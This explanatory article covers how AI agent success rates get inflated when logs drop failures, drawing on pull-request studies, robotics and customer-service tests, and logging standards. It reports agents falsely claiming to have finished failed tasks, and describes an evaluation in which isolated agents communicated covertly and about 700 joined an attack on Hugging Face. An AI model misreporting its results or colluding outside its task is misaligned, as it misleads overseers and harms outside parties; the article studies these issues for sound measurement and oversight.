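Suppose a developer has 100 tasks and gives a group of agents the 40 that look suitable. The group succeeds at 30, and the log records all 40 attempts, so the logged success rate is 75%. If the group would have solved only 10 of the other 60 tasks, its success rate on all 100 would be 40%. A developer who plans to give the group every task needs to know the 40% rate, but can't calculate it from the log, which doesn't cover tasks the group never attempted.

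Developers give different tools different work. Much of the evidence comes from pull requests, or proposals to merge a change into a software project. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that bug fixes made up 41.6% of the pull requests from GitHub's Copilot, while new features made up 52.5% of those from Claude Code. Projects accepted 82.1% of documentation changes but only 66.1% of new features, so two equally good tools would have different acceptance rates if one of them got more documentation work. The mix also changes over time. From the early to the late part of the data, the share of new features rose by 9.8 percentage points for Cognition's Devin and fell by 5.7 points for OpenAI's Codex. These figures cover only work that led to a pull request, so we can't tell from them which tasks developers kept for themselves.

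In other cases, a developer sees an agent heading in the wrong direction and closes the session, so the project never receives anything. Because developers abandon these attempts when they are failing, the attempts that remain are skewed toward success.

### Three acceptance rates for the same tools

Pull requests are the largest public record of what coding agents do. The AIDev data set lists 930,292 of them from five tools, and researchers mostly use the 33,596 in projects with more than 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) reports the share of submitted pull requests that were merged. Averaged over ten task types, the share was 0.83 for Codex and 0.45 for Copilot.

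Pinna and colleagues started from the same 33,596 pull requests but kept only 7,156. They required that the pull request had closed, that the project had one of two permissive licenses, and that somebody other than the creator had left a review or comment. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, collected closed pull requests from popular Python projects up to November 2025. The three studies rank the tools differently:

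| Tool | Rahman and colleagues: all submitted | Pinna and colleagues: closed, with a review or comment | Mazloomzadeh and colleagues: closed, Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 83% | 78% | 90% |
| Cursor | 67% | 75% | 54% |
| Claude Code | 66% | 72% | 76% |
| Devin | 55% | 62% | 38% |
| Copilot | 45% | 68% | 69% |

Codex has the highest overall acceptance rate with or without the filter Pinna and colleagues apply, but the filter shrinks its lead over Copilot from 38 percentage points to 10. Judging from the published figures, about 23% of the excluded Copilot pull requests had merged, compared with about 83% of the excluded Codex ones. The filter therefore removed mostly failures for Copilot and mostly successes for Codex. For changes to tests, it lowered Codex's acceptance rate from 84% to 60%, below Devin's.

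Rahman and colleagues' figure of 0.66 for Claude Code also depends on how the task types are averaged. It gives 3 performance improvements the same weight as 250 new features. Weighting each task type by its number of pull requests lowers the rate to about 0.59.

The studies also differ on open pull requests, which Rahman and colleagues' measure counts as not accepted and the other two studies leave out. The proportion can be small, as in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026), where about 4.5% of agent pull requests in a sample of 404 active projects were still open when the data ended. But omitting open pull requests will raise the acceptance rate if projects merge good changes quickly and leave weak ones open for months.

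### When the pull request opens

All three studies include only work that reached a pull request. If a tool opens a pull request as soon as it starts work, its failed attempts appear in the data as pull requests that never merge. If a developer looks at the finished change before deciding whether to open one, many failures leave no public record.

Suppose two tools each make 100 attempts, and each produces 50 changes that the project would accept. The early tool opens a pull request for all 100 attempts, and 50 merge, a rate of 50%. Developers using the late tool discard 40 attempts and open pull requests for the other 60, of which 48 merge, a rate of 80%. The late tool contributes two fewer changes to the project, because its users discarded two good ones, but its acceptance rate is 30 percentage points higher.

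Discards of this sort could explain the entire gap between Codex and Copilot. If both tools succeeded in 45% of attempts, and developers discarded 46% of Codex's attempts, all of them failures, Codex's recorded success rate would be 83%. That would mean about 18,000 unseen attempts in addition to its 21,799 pull requests. The AIDev data contain no count of attempts that ended before a pull request, so they neither support nor exclude this explanation.

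The account used to open a pull request is an indirect clue to the stage at which it was opened. According to Russo, Copilot and Devin open pull requests through their own bot accounts, whereas Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use the account of the developer who launched them. In Rahman and colleagues' figures, the three tools that use a developer's account have the three highest rates, as we would expect if those developers saw the work first. However, the account doesn't establish the stage, because a developer can tell an agent to open a pull request at once, and a bot can wait until its tests pass. The pattern also fails in the Python projects, where Copilot ranks above Cursor.

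Of the agent pull requests that were merged, 57.7% were merged within six minutes of opening. That leaves little time for review, so whoever merged them had probably decided beforehand or did not check the change closely. Russo also found that project owners or members launched at least 43.8% of agent pull requests in the projects studied, compared with 27.8% of the human ones. Many of these people can probably merge their own agent's work. Rahman and colleagues found no review comments on 98.2% of Codex's pull requests. For such changes, developers may have done the main selection themselves before opening the pull request.

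### A different threshold in each project

Even a complete list of pull requests would have no fixed threshold for success, because each project decides what to accept. Russo measured how much projects differ, using a model that, like Tobit, assumes an unobserved continuous score behind each decision. After adjusting for the size and type of the change, the tool that made it, and features of the project such as its popularity and language, differences between projects still accounted for 26% of the variation in rejection.

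If a typical project rejects 25% of agent pull requests, a project one standard deviation stricter would reject about 49% of similar ones, and a project one standard deviation more lenient would reject about 10%. Across the same 280 projects, differences between projects accounted for 27% of the variation for agents and 13% for people. Pooling all projects under one threshold is therefore a worse mistake with agents than with human contributors.

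Differences in success rates could come from stricter maintainers or harder tasks. A higher acceptance threshold and a lower average score have the same effect on the success rate, so accept-or-reject decisions can't separate the two.

An accepted change may also fail to do the task properly, since, as Pinna and colleagues point out, merged changes may contain bugs. But Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with the same number from people and found that the agents' changes were about as likely to introduce bugs, or less likely.

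### Failures with thin records

Failures can leave less of a record than successes even when researchers control the whole test. In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had eight coding agents operate simulated robots. In one setting, the agent had full access to the simulator, could reset it without limit, and usually had to submit a trajectory, which is a recording of the robot's movements. A separate program replayed the trajectory to check whether the robot had done the task.

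Of the 5,272 failed attempts the researchers examined across all settings, 422 left nothing to replay because the agent never submitted anything. All 422 came from the setting with full access, where they made up more than a fifth of the failures. The count per agent ranged from 1 for GPT-6 Astra and 2 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 134 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

Wang and colleagues counted these attempts as failures, which they could do because they knew which tests each agent had started. A log made only from submitted trajectories would lose them:

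| Agent | Tests passed, of 391 | Success rate | Rate if missing trajectories are dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 303 | 77% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 232 | 59% | 60% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 167 | 43% | 65% |

Dropping the missing trajectories would move Gemini 4 Argon from third place to second, because so many of its failures left no trajectory. In 79 of its 134 missing trajectories, the provider's content filter blocked a reply and the agent software then ended the session. Codex instead resends a blocked request, and Claude Code asks the model to continue. The number of failures that go unrecorded can therefore depend on how the software around the model handles errors.

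Another 101 failures had records that didn't show how far the attempt had got. Together with the missing trajectories and the attempts that a content filter had cut off, this left 601 failures out of the statistics on individual stages of a task. No successes were excluded for these reasons, so the share of successes among the attempts analyzed rose from 22% to 24%. That change is small overall but would be large for particular agents.

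Successful attempts can also be the ones with missing data. Russo could not measure how busy the target branch was for 10.9% of agent pull requests, because the branch no longer existed or the creation time was unknown. Of these pull requests, 84% had merged, compared with 60% of the rest, so dropping every incomplete row would have lowered the merge rate by two or three percentage points. Entire projects can also be missing, as 33 of the 404 in Russo's sample were no longer accessible. Analysts can't assume that missing data always belongs to failures, but if the outcome is recorded and only some other detail is missing, they can often check whether successes or failures are more affected.

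### Budget stops and parser failures

An attempt that uses up a preset budget without succeeding has failed under that budget. An analyst can treat it as censored, as with Astra's failures at $300.

As with the people in METR's data, the reason an attempt stopped matters. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) requires that, for a given task, the stopping time be independent of when the outcome would have become clear, and that the stop itself add no information beyond what had already happened. A limit of 30 steps for every attempt meets both conditions, even though hard tasks reach it more often. A monitor that halts attempts when they look likely to fail violates them.

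Raghu and colleagues applied this distinction to 500 runs of an agent on WebShop, a simulated online store. The agent finished 163 runs and reached the step limit in 145. The other 192 ended because the software could not parse the agent's output. The researchers treated the runs that reached the step limit as censored. They excluded the 192 because the agent itself had produced the malformed output, and an agent that does so is plausibly less likely to succeed anyway.

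Suppose 50 of 100 runs are going well and would succeed 80% of the time, while the other 50 are confused and would succeed 20% of the time. Without interruptions, 50 runs would succeed. If a power cut stops 20 runs at random, about 40 of the other 80 succeed, which is still 50%. But if parser failures stop 20 of the confused runs, 46 of the other 80 succeed, or 57.5%. An analyst who treats the parser failures as random interruptions will overestimate how often the agent would have succeeded without them.

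Raghu and colleagues could reasonably exclude parser failures because they were testing how to score an agent's forecasts of its own success. Excluding them from a success rate would be a mistake, because the agent started those runs and did not complete them. Even if all 163 finished runs had succeeded, the rate would be 163 out of 500, or 33%. Excluding the parser failures would raise it to 53%, and also excluding the runs stopped by the budget limit would raise it to 100%.

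The agent's stated confidence would not have revealed the missing runs. Its average confidence differed by less than one percentage point between runs that hit the limit, which averaged 30 steps, and runs that finished, which averaged about 10.

### Overwritten retries and discarded transcripts

If a log has one row per task, a successful retry may replace the failure before it. The row shows that the group eventually solved the task, but not how many budgets it used. In the standard setting of the robotics test, some tasks allowed the agent to reset the simulator. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 34% of tests when scored on its final result, but on only 26% when scored before any reset. In an additional experiment with almost unlimited resets and the option to save its position, only 14% of its successes came on the first try. Success after many resets is a legitimate measure, but it is a very poor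 estimate of the chance of success on a single try.

Discarding a subagent's transcript is less harmful if the log still records whether the whole attempt succeeded. Analysts can still calculate the group's success rate, but they lose evidence about individual members, including whether they fail on the same tasks.

The opposite gap arises when a system records each agent's results but not the group's. Russo describes an internal OpenAI evaluation in July 2026, in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged messages through a shared software server. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An automated scorer graded each agent on its own task. Such scores don't record joint projects, whether they succeed or fail.

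### Filters before release

Some data sets leave out failures on purpose, because developers usually want successful runs for training new agents. *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) notes that collections such as SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and SWE-smith commonly select runs that passed the tests. Anyone who later uses such a collection to estimate how often agents succeed is working from a log that contains only successes.

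A milder filter can also distort the success rate. Sahoo and colleagues collected 2,614 runs of a coding agent on 60 software tasks, and 53% passed. Their analysis needed at least five passing runs per task, and 47 tasks met that requirement. Of the 1,815 runs they released, 63% passed. The selection removed some of the hardest tasks, though the released data look complete because they still contain 679 failures. This resembles the income experiment that Hausman and Wise studied, where selection on one outcome distorted otherwise complete records.

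### Failures that enter the log as successes

Failed attempts can also stay in the log mislabeled as successes. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 customer-service conversations in which agents from eight model families had to change a booking, issue a refund or fix a phone. According to an automated check of the database afterwards, the agents succeeded in 8,146 cases and failed in 1,730. In 616 of the failures (36%), the agent claimed in its last message that it had done the task.

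The share of failures that ended in such a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Thinking. These percentages are approximate because Advani identified the claims by searching for typical phrases and could not classify 21% of the failures. People who checked a sample of 200 classified failures agreed with 91.5% of the labels. In the phone-support conversations, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, only 3% of failures ended in a false claim. Advani treats the idea that independent checks reduce false claims as a hypothesis, because only one of the three subject areas allowed such checks.

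If a log recorded every success the agents claimed, it would have 8,146 true entries and 616 false ones, so about 7% of its entries would be wrong. The agents in this test succeeded 82% of the time. With a low success rate, the share of wrong entries would probably be larger, because there would be many more failures to mislabel as successes.

Take the group from the opening example, which makes 100 attempts and succeeds in 12. Assume that every true success enters the log, along with every failure that the group claims as a success:

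| Share of failures claimed as successes | False entries | Lines in the log | Share of lines that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 11 | 23 | 48% |
| 36% | 31 | 43 | 72% |
| 79% | 70 | 82 | 85% |

In the middle case, the log has 43 lines instead of 12, and nearly three quarters of them are failures. An operator who knew the group had made 100 attempts would calculate a success rate of 43%, more than three times the true rate.

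The operator can use the false entries to estimate the total number of failures, including those missing from the log. Suppose the operator checks all 43 lines and finds that 31 are false. If the operator also knew that the group claims success in 36% of its failures, 31 false entries would imply about 87 failures, almost exactly the true number. But that percentage must come from a test with complete records, and it varies widely. At 13%, the same 31 entries would imply 238 failures and a success rate of 5%. At 79%, they would imply 39 failures and a success rate of 24%. The percentage also depends on the tasks. On AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks in simulated apps, Advani found that agents falsely claimed success in 88% of failures on the easiest tasks and 70% on the hardest. The analysis excluded 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without reporting an outcome.

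False entries can also bias truncated regression. On AppWorld's easiest tasks, agents that falsely claimed success had made an average of 23 calls to the apps, compared with 37 for agents that admitted failure. In a log of costs, such early claims would look like cheap successes. The logged costs would then lie well below the budget, so the fitted model would imply that few attempts had run out of money.

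Asking another language model to check the conversations didn't help much. Advani tested five models as judges, with several sets of instructions, and compared them with a simple classifier based on word frequencies. When each method selected 10% of conversations for human review, the best judge caught 13% of the false successes and the classifier caught 72%. The judges tended to label conversations as successes when the closing message was confident. Half of the conversations the classifier selected were false alarms, so it could not replace checking the database.

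### Lucky passes

In a lucky pass, unlike a false success, the work does pass the tests. Sahoo and colleagues use the term for runs that reach a working solution through a poor process, such as repeating failed edits, breaking working code, or never checking the result. They scored each run partly by comparing it with other passing runs on the same task. Of 1,136 passing runs, 122 (10.7%) were lucky by this measure, and the share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across eight models. The cutoff for counting a run as lucky is partly a convention, so the differences between models are more informative than the overall percentage.

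Lucky passes belong in the success rate because it counts outcomes regardless of how the agent reached them. They would matter more for predicting whether the agent would succeed again. Sahoo and colleagues graded how the agent worked but did not test whether lucky runs are harder to repeat.

A quality score of this kind does not supply the continuous measure that truncated regression needs. The method assumes that the latent score determines the outcome, so every passing run on a task must score higher than every failing one. In the researchers' pilot data, a version of their score placed a randomly chosen passing run above a randomly chosen failing one only about three quarters of the time. The passing runs' scores therefore have no sharp lower edge from which to estimate the failures.

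## What to record so that the success rate can be estimated

An operator who sets up the records before the work starts can prevent most of these losses with little effort. The minimum is a count of attempts, which is enough to estimate the overall success rate. Adding a row for each failure, with its task and budget, lets the operator estimate the success rate for each kind of task. The log is then censored data, so the operator can also use Tobit to estimate the latent score or the effect of a larger budget. Records of each subagent, and of why each attempt stopped, help explain the failures.

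### A register of attempts

In an attempt register, the software writes one line for each attempt before the agents begin. If the register for the opening example has 100 lines and the log has 12 verified successes, the success rate is 12%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 20% if the attempts are independent. The calculation needs no assumption about how scores are distributed.

The line has to be written when the attempt starts, because an attempt that crashes may never reach the code that records its end. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, stores each operation as a "span" with a start and an end. OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK* says that the built-in processors pass on only finished spans, so if the machine running a group fails halfway through, the span for the whole attempt never reaches the log. The batching processor also drops spans when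 its queue is full, by default at 2,048, and a large team is more likely than a single agent to fill it. Developers can add code that runs when a span starts, which is the right place to write the register.

Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose a signed record that links coding agents' sessions to the commit (the saved change) they produced. The software creates this record only once the commit exists, so an abandoned attempt can have session logs but no signed record. The signature reveals later edits to the record but doesn't stop someone from deleting it. Numbering attempts consecutively helps, because deleting any entry except the last leaves a gap.

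The operator also has to decide how to count attempts that crashed. The log tool described in the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect log* has one command that excludes tests from the results and another that scores them as empty attempts. The second command is the right one for estimating the success rate, because it keeps crashed attempts in the count.

### When the log contains some failures

Many logs have no register but do contain some failures. Suppose the log holds every success and a share r of the failures, and the true success rate is p. The share of successes among the logged attempts is then

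s = p / (p + r(1 − p)).

Solving for p gives

p = rs / (1 − s + rs).

If the log holds every success and a tenth of the failures, and 90% of the logged attempts are successes, then p is 0.09/0.19, or 47%. For every 100 logged attempts, the 10 logged failures represent 100 actual failures, so the group succeeded in 90 of 190 attempts.

| Share of failures logged, r | True rate if 90% of lines are successes | True rate if 50% of lines are successes |
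|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 50% |
| 50% | 82% | 33% |
| 20% | 64% | 17% |
| 10% | 47% | 9% |
| 5% | 31% | 5% |
| 1% | 8% | 1% |

In a success-only log, s is 1 and r is 0, so the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. If the log also misses some successes, r becomes the share of failures that are logged divided by the share of successes that are logged.

The logging share r can change even when the agents do not. Suppose the true rate stays at 47% and a software update raises r from 10% to 20%, perhaps because the log now includes crashes. The share of successes in the log falls from 90% to 82%, so the group appears to have become worse. The logging share can also differ between teams, which distorts comparisons between them. If large teams crash more often and crashes leave no record, r is lower for them, and each team size needs its own correction.

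### Auditing a random sample

To estimate r, an auditor can draw attempts at random from a source that doesn't depend on the log, such as the job scheduler or the billing system, find out how each one ended, and check whether the log contains it. The sample can't come from the log itself, because the log doesn't contain the missing failures.

Suppose the auditor follows 400 attempts, of which 190 succeed and 210 fail, and finds 21 of the failures in the log. The estimate of r is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 15%. If s is 90%, the formula gives a success rate between 37% and 57%.

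The audit also gives a direct estimate of 47.5% (190/400), with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. This is twice as precise as the formula's estimate, so the operator should use it for the period the audit covers. The estimate of r is useful for other periods if logging worked the same way in them. Both margins assume independent attempts and would be wider if many of the 400 were on the same few tasks.

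If the scheduler's list includes every attempt, the operator can calculate the success rate by dividing the number of verified successes by the number of attempts listed. An audit is most useful when the list covers only part of the work or when nobody has verified the logged successes. If the successes are unverified, the auditor has to examine the actual results.

### Planted tasks

An operator can also slip tasks with known answers into the ordinary queue. The operator knows how many tasks were planted, and so can count the failures missing from the log. Suppose the group solves 80 of 200 planted tasks, and the log contains those 80 successes and 12 of the 120 failures. The success rate on the planted tasks is 40%, and r, the share of failures that are logged, is 10%.

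An operator can measure false successes by planting impossible tasks. If the operator plants 50 and the log lists 18 as solved, all 18 entries are false, so the group reported 36% of its failures on these tasks as successes. That percentage may not hold for other tasks, as Advani's results showed.

Planted tasks represent the whole queue only if they are as hard as ordinary tasks and the agents, users and logging software treat them the same way. The second condition often fails. A planted task usually has no impatient customer who might close the session, so planted tasks can't be used to estimate how many failures go unlogged because a customer left.

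### Tasks fixed in advance

Publishing the list of tasks before work starts, as FrontierMath Erdős did for mathematics, lets readers know the number of attempts. The success rate on the list applies to future work only if the list resembles that work and nobody removes tasks after seeing the results.

*ToolBottleneckBench* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) kept such a count for 21 combinations of a model and its settings. Single agents worked on synthetic office tasks involving accounts, email, files and calendars. In one part of the test, a search program first chose 16 tools from a catalog of up to 2,048. If it missed a tool the task required, the model was not called and the episode counted as a failure. This happened in 1,113 of 4,536 episodes, and a log of model calls would omit those 1,113. The researchers also kept nine episodes that failed because of faulty infrastructure and counted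 them as failures.

### Keeping a sample and weighting it

Storing full records of every attempt may cost too much. The operator can then keep each record with a known probability and give it a weight of one divided by that probability. If πᵢ is the probability of keeping attempt i, then

estimated success rate = (sum of 1/πᵢ over logged successes) / (sum of 1/πᵢ over all logged attempts).

OpenTelemetry's *TraceState Handling* defines a field that stores a threshold from which an analyst can calculate the sampling probability. The document calls the inverse of that probability the "adjusted count". A span kept with a probability of 25% has an adjusted count of 4.

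If the operator keeps every success and a random tenth of the failures, the partial-logging formula still applies, but with r now set by the operator. With 90 successes and 10 failures in the log, the estimate is again 47%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 36% to 69% because 10 failures are a small sample.

Weighting requires every attempt to have a known, nonzero probability of selection. In a success-only log, failures have zero probability of selection, so weighting can't recover them. The adjusted count accounts only for deliberate sampling, so the weights are too small if a full queue discards more spans. If analysts must estimate the probabilities from recorded characteristics, they need the stronger assumption that nothing else linked to success affects which attempts enter the log.

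Sampling works best alongside a complete count. OpenTelemetry's AlwaysRecord setting lets the software count every span while sending only a sample to storage. With the count of 190 attempts, the success rate would be exactly 90/190, and the ten sampled failures would be needed only to study what went wrong.

### Reporting bounds when the failures are gone

If none of these remedies is available, the operator can follow Manski's approach and report the range of success rates compatible with the data. *ToolBottleneckBench* shows how to do this for episodes that stopped before their outcome was clear. It studies how agents' success changes when the menu of tools grows from 8 to 128. An episode ended if any response reached the limit of 1,024 tokens. Of the 3,024 episodes with each menu, 48 failed this way with the small menu and 411 with the large one.

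Counting all of these as failures, the larger menu lowered the success rate by 12.3 percentage points. The bounds come from assuming the extremes:

- If the 48 would have succeeded and the 411 would still have failed, the effect is −12.3 − 48/3,024, or −13.9 points.
- If the 48 would still have failed and the 411 would have succeeded, it is −12.3 + 411/3,024, or +1.3 points.

These bounds include both positive and negative effects, so the researchers collected more data. They reran the six configurations with most of the cut-off episodes, using a token limit 16 times as high. Their average effect shrank from −43.7 points to −2.7, so most of the loss came from the original token limit.

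Raghu and colleagues scored cut-off runs as failures when they had no estimate of how the runs would have ended, and called this a pessimistic approximation. This scoring gives the exact success rate within the budget, but only a lower bound on the success rate with more time or money. Counting the cut-off runs as successes gives the upper bound.

When only successes are logged, recording the total bill can considerably narrow the range of possible success rates. Suppose the bill is $470, the 12 logged successes account for $30 of it, and no attempt could cost more than $5. The failures then cost $440, so there were at least 88 of them, and the success rate is at most 12%. If every attempt cost at least $1, there were at most 440 failures, and the success rate is at least 2.7%.

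An honest report would give 12 verified successes, an unknown number of attempts, a success rate between 2.7% and 12%, and the assumptions about how much of their budget attempts used. A single figure of 12% would be justified only if every failure used its whole budget. Crashes that used none of their budget would remove the lower bound but not the upper one.

### What to store for a group

A group needs more fields than a single agent, because its membership can change during an attempt:

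| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Attempt number and start time | Supplies the count and exposes gaps |
| Task, its type, and who selected it | Allows success rates by type and reveals selection |
| Limits on money, time, steps and tokens | Defines the budget to which the success rate applies |
| Maximum and actual team size, models, tools | Separates different configurations |
| Number of retries and links to earlier attempts | Prevents a retry from replacing a failure |
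| Outcome and cost of each subagent | Shows whether members fail on the same tasks |
| Reason for stopping and amount spent | Distinguishes budget stops, crashes and cancellations |
| Result, who or what judged it, and by which criteria | Allows someone to find false successes and grade again |

One model name may refer to different underlying models over time, so the auditing system in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) records both the model requested and the model the provider reports.

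The log should record why a run stopped separately from the diagnosis of its failure. The grader in *ToolBottleneckBench* checked requirements in a fixed order and labeled each failure with the first requirement the agent had not met. It labeled 849 failures "selection", which suggests that the agent chose the wrong tool, but none of those agents had called any tool, and 838 had hit the token limit.

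A grader can mark a failure as a success or a success as a failure, so the record should include the evidence behind each judgment. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recommend storing the grader's input, criteria and decision. They reviewed τ-Bench Airline, a test in which agents handle simulated airline customers, and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. They could not have found the errors from pass/fail results alone. After they removed the faulty tasks, the share of tasks on which an agent succeeded in all five of five tries rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged over 13 agents.

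### Current standards

No established standard guarantees a usable success rate. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields for the agent's identity, the model, token counts and the type of any error, but its status is "Development", so the fields may still change. It also has a field for why a model stopped generating text, but that field describes a single response, and an agent can finish its last response normally after doing the task wrong.

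Kainan and Hershman's format has fields for the result, the start and end times, and the people who reviewed the work. The link from a subagent's session to its parent is optional, although an operator needs it to reconstruct a group. The format has no dedicated field for the budget, but the budget could go in the section for custom data.

Research on agent logs has concentrated on recording each run in more detail. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies and compared logging methods by ten criteria, such as whether they capture messages between agents, inputs and results, or reasoning. The criteria don't include whether the log covers every attempt that started. They also warn that detailed logs may not provide sufficient evidence. A log with a perfect transcript of every success but no record of failures is one example.

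### Storage, privacy and labor

An operator who can't store every transcript can still keep a one-line record of every attempt, which matters more for estimating the success rate. A line with the fields in the table might take 500 bytes, plus a little for each subagent, so a million attempts would need roughly half a gigabyte. A transcript of 128,000 tokens takes about half a megabyte, so a million of them would need about 500 gigabytes.

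Short records also protect privacy. OpenTelemetry makes storing prompts and messages optional, and attempts can be counted without them. Where transcripts are necessary, for example to check a grader, Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing identifying details and giving independent evaluators controlled access. If a customer asks for a session to be deleted, the operator can delete its contents and, where the law allows, keep an anonymous line with the outcome. Deleting the whole line would raise the recorded success rate if dissatisfied customers make more of these requests. Even a short line can identify someone if the task is unusual, so it is safer to record a broad task type than a full description.

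Checking the outcomes will probably take more work than storing them. At 15 minutes per attempt, the audit of 400 attempts would take 100 hours. An audit of 100 would take 25 hours, and its margin of error, about 10 percentage points, would still be small enough to distinguish a success rate of 47% from the 90% in the log.
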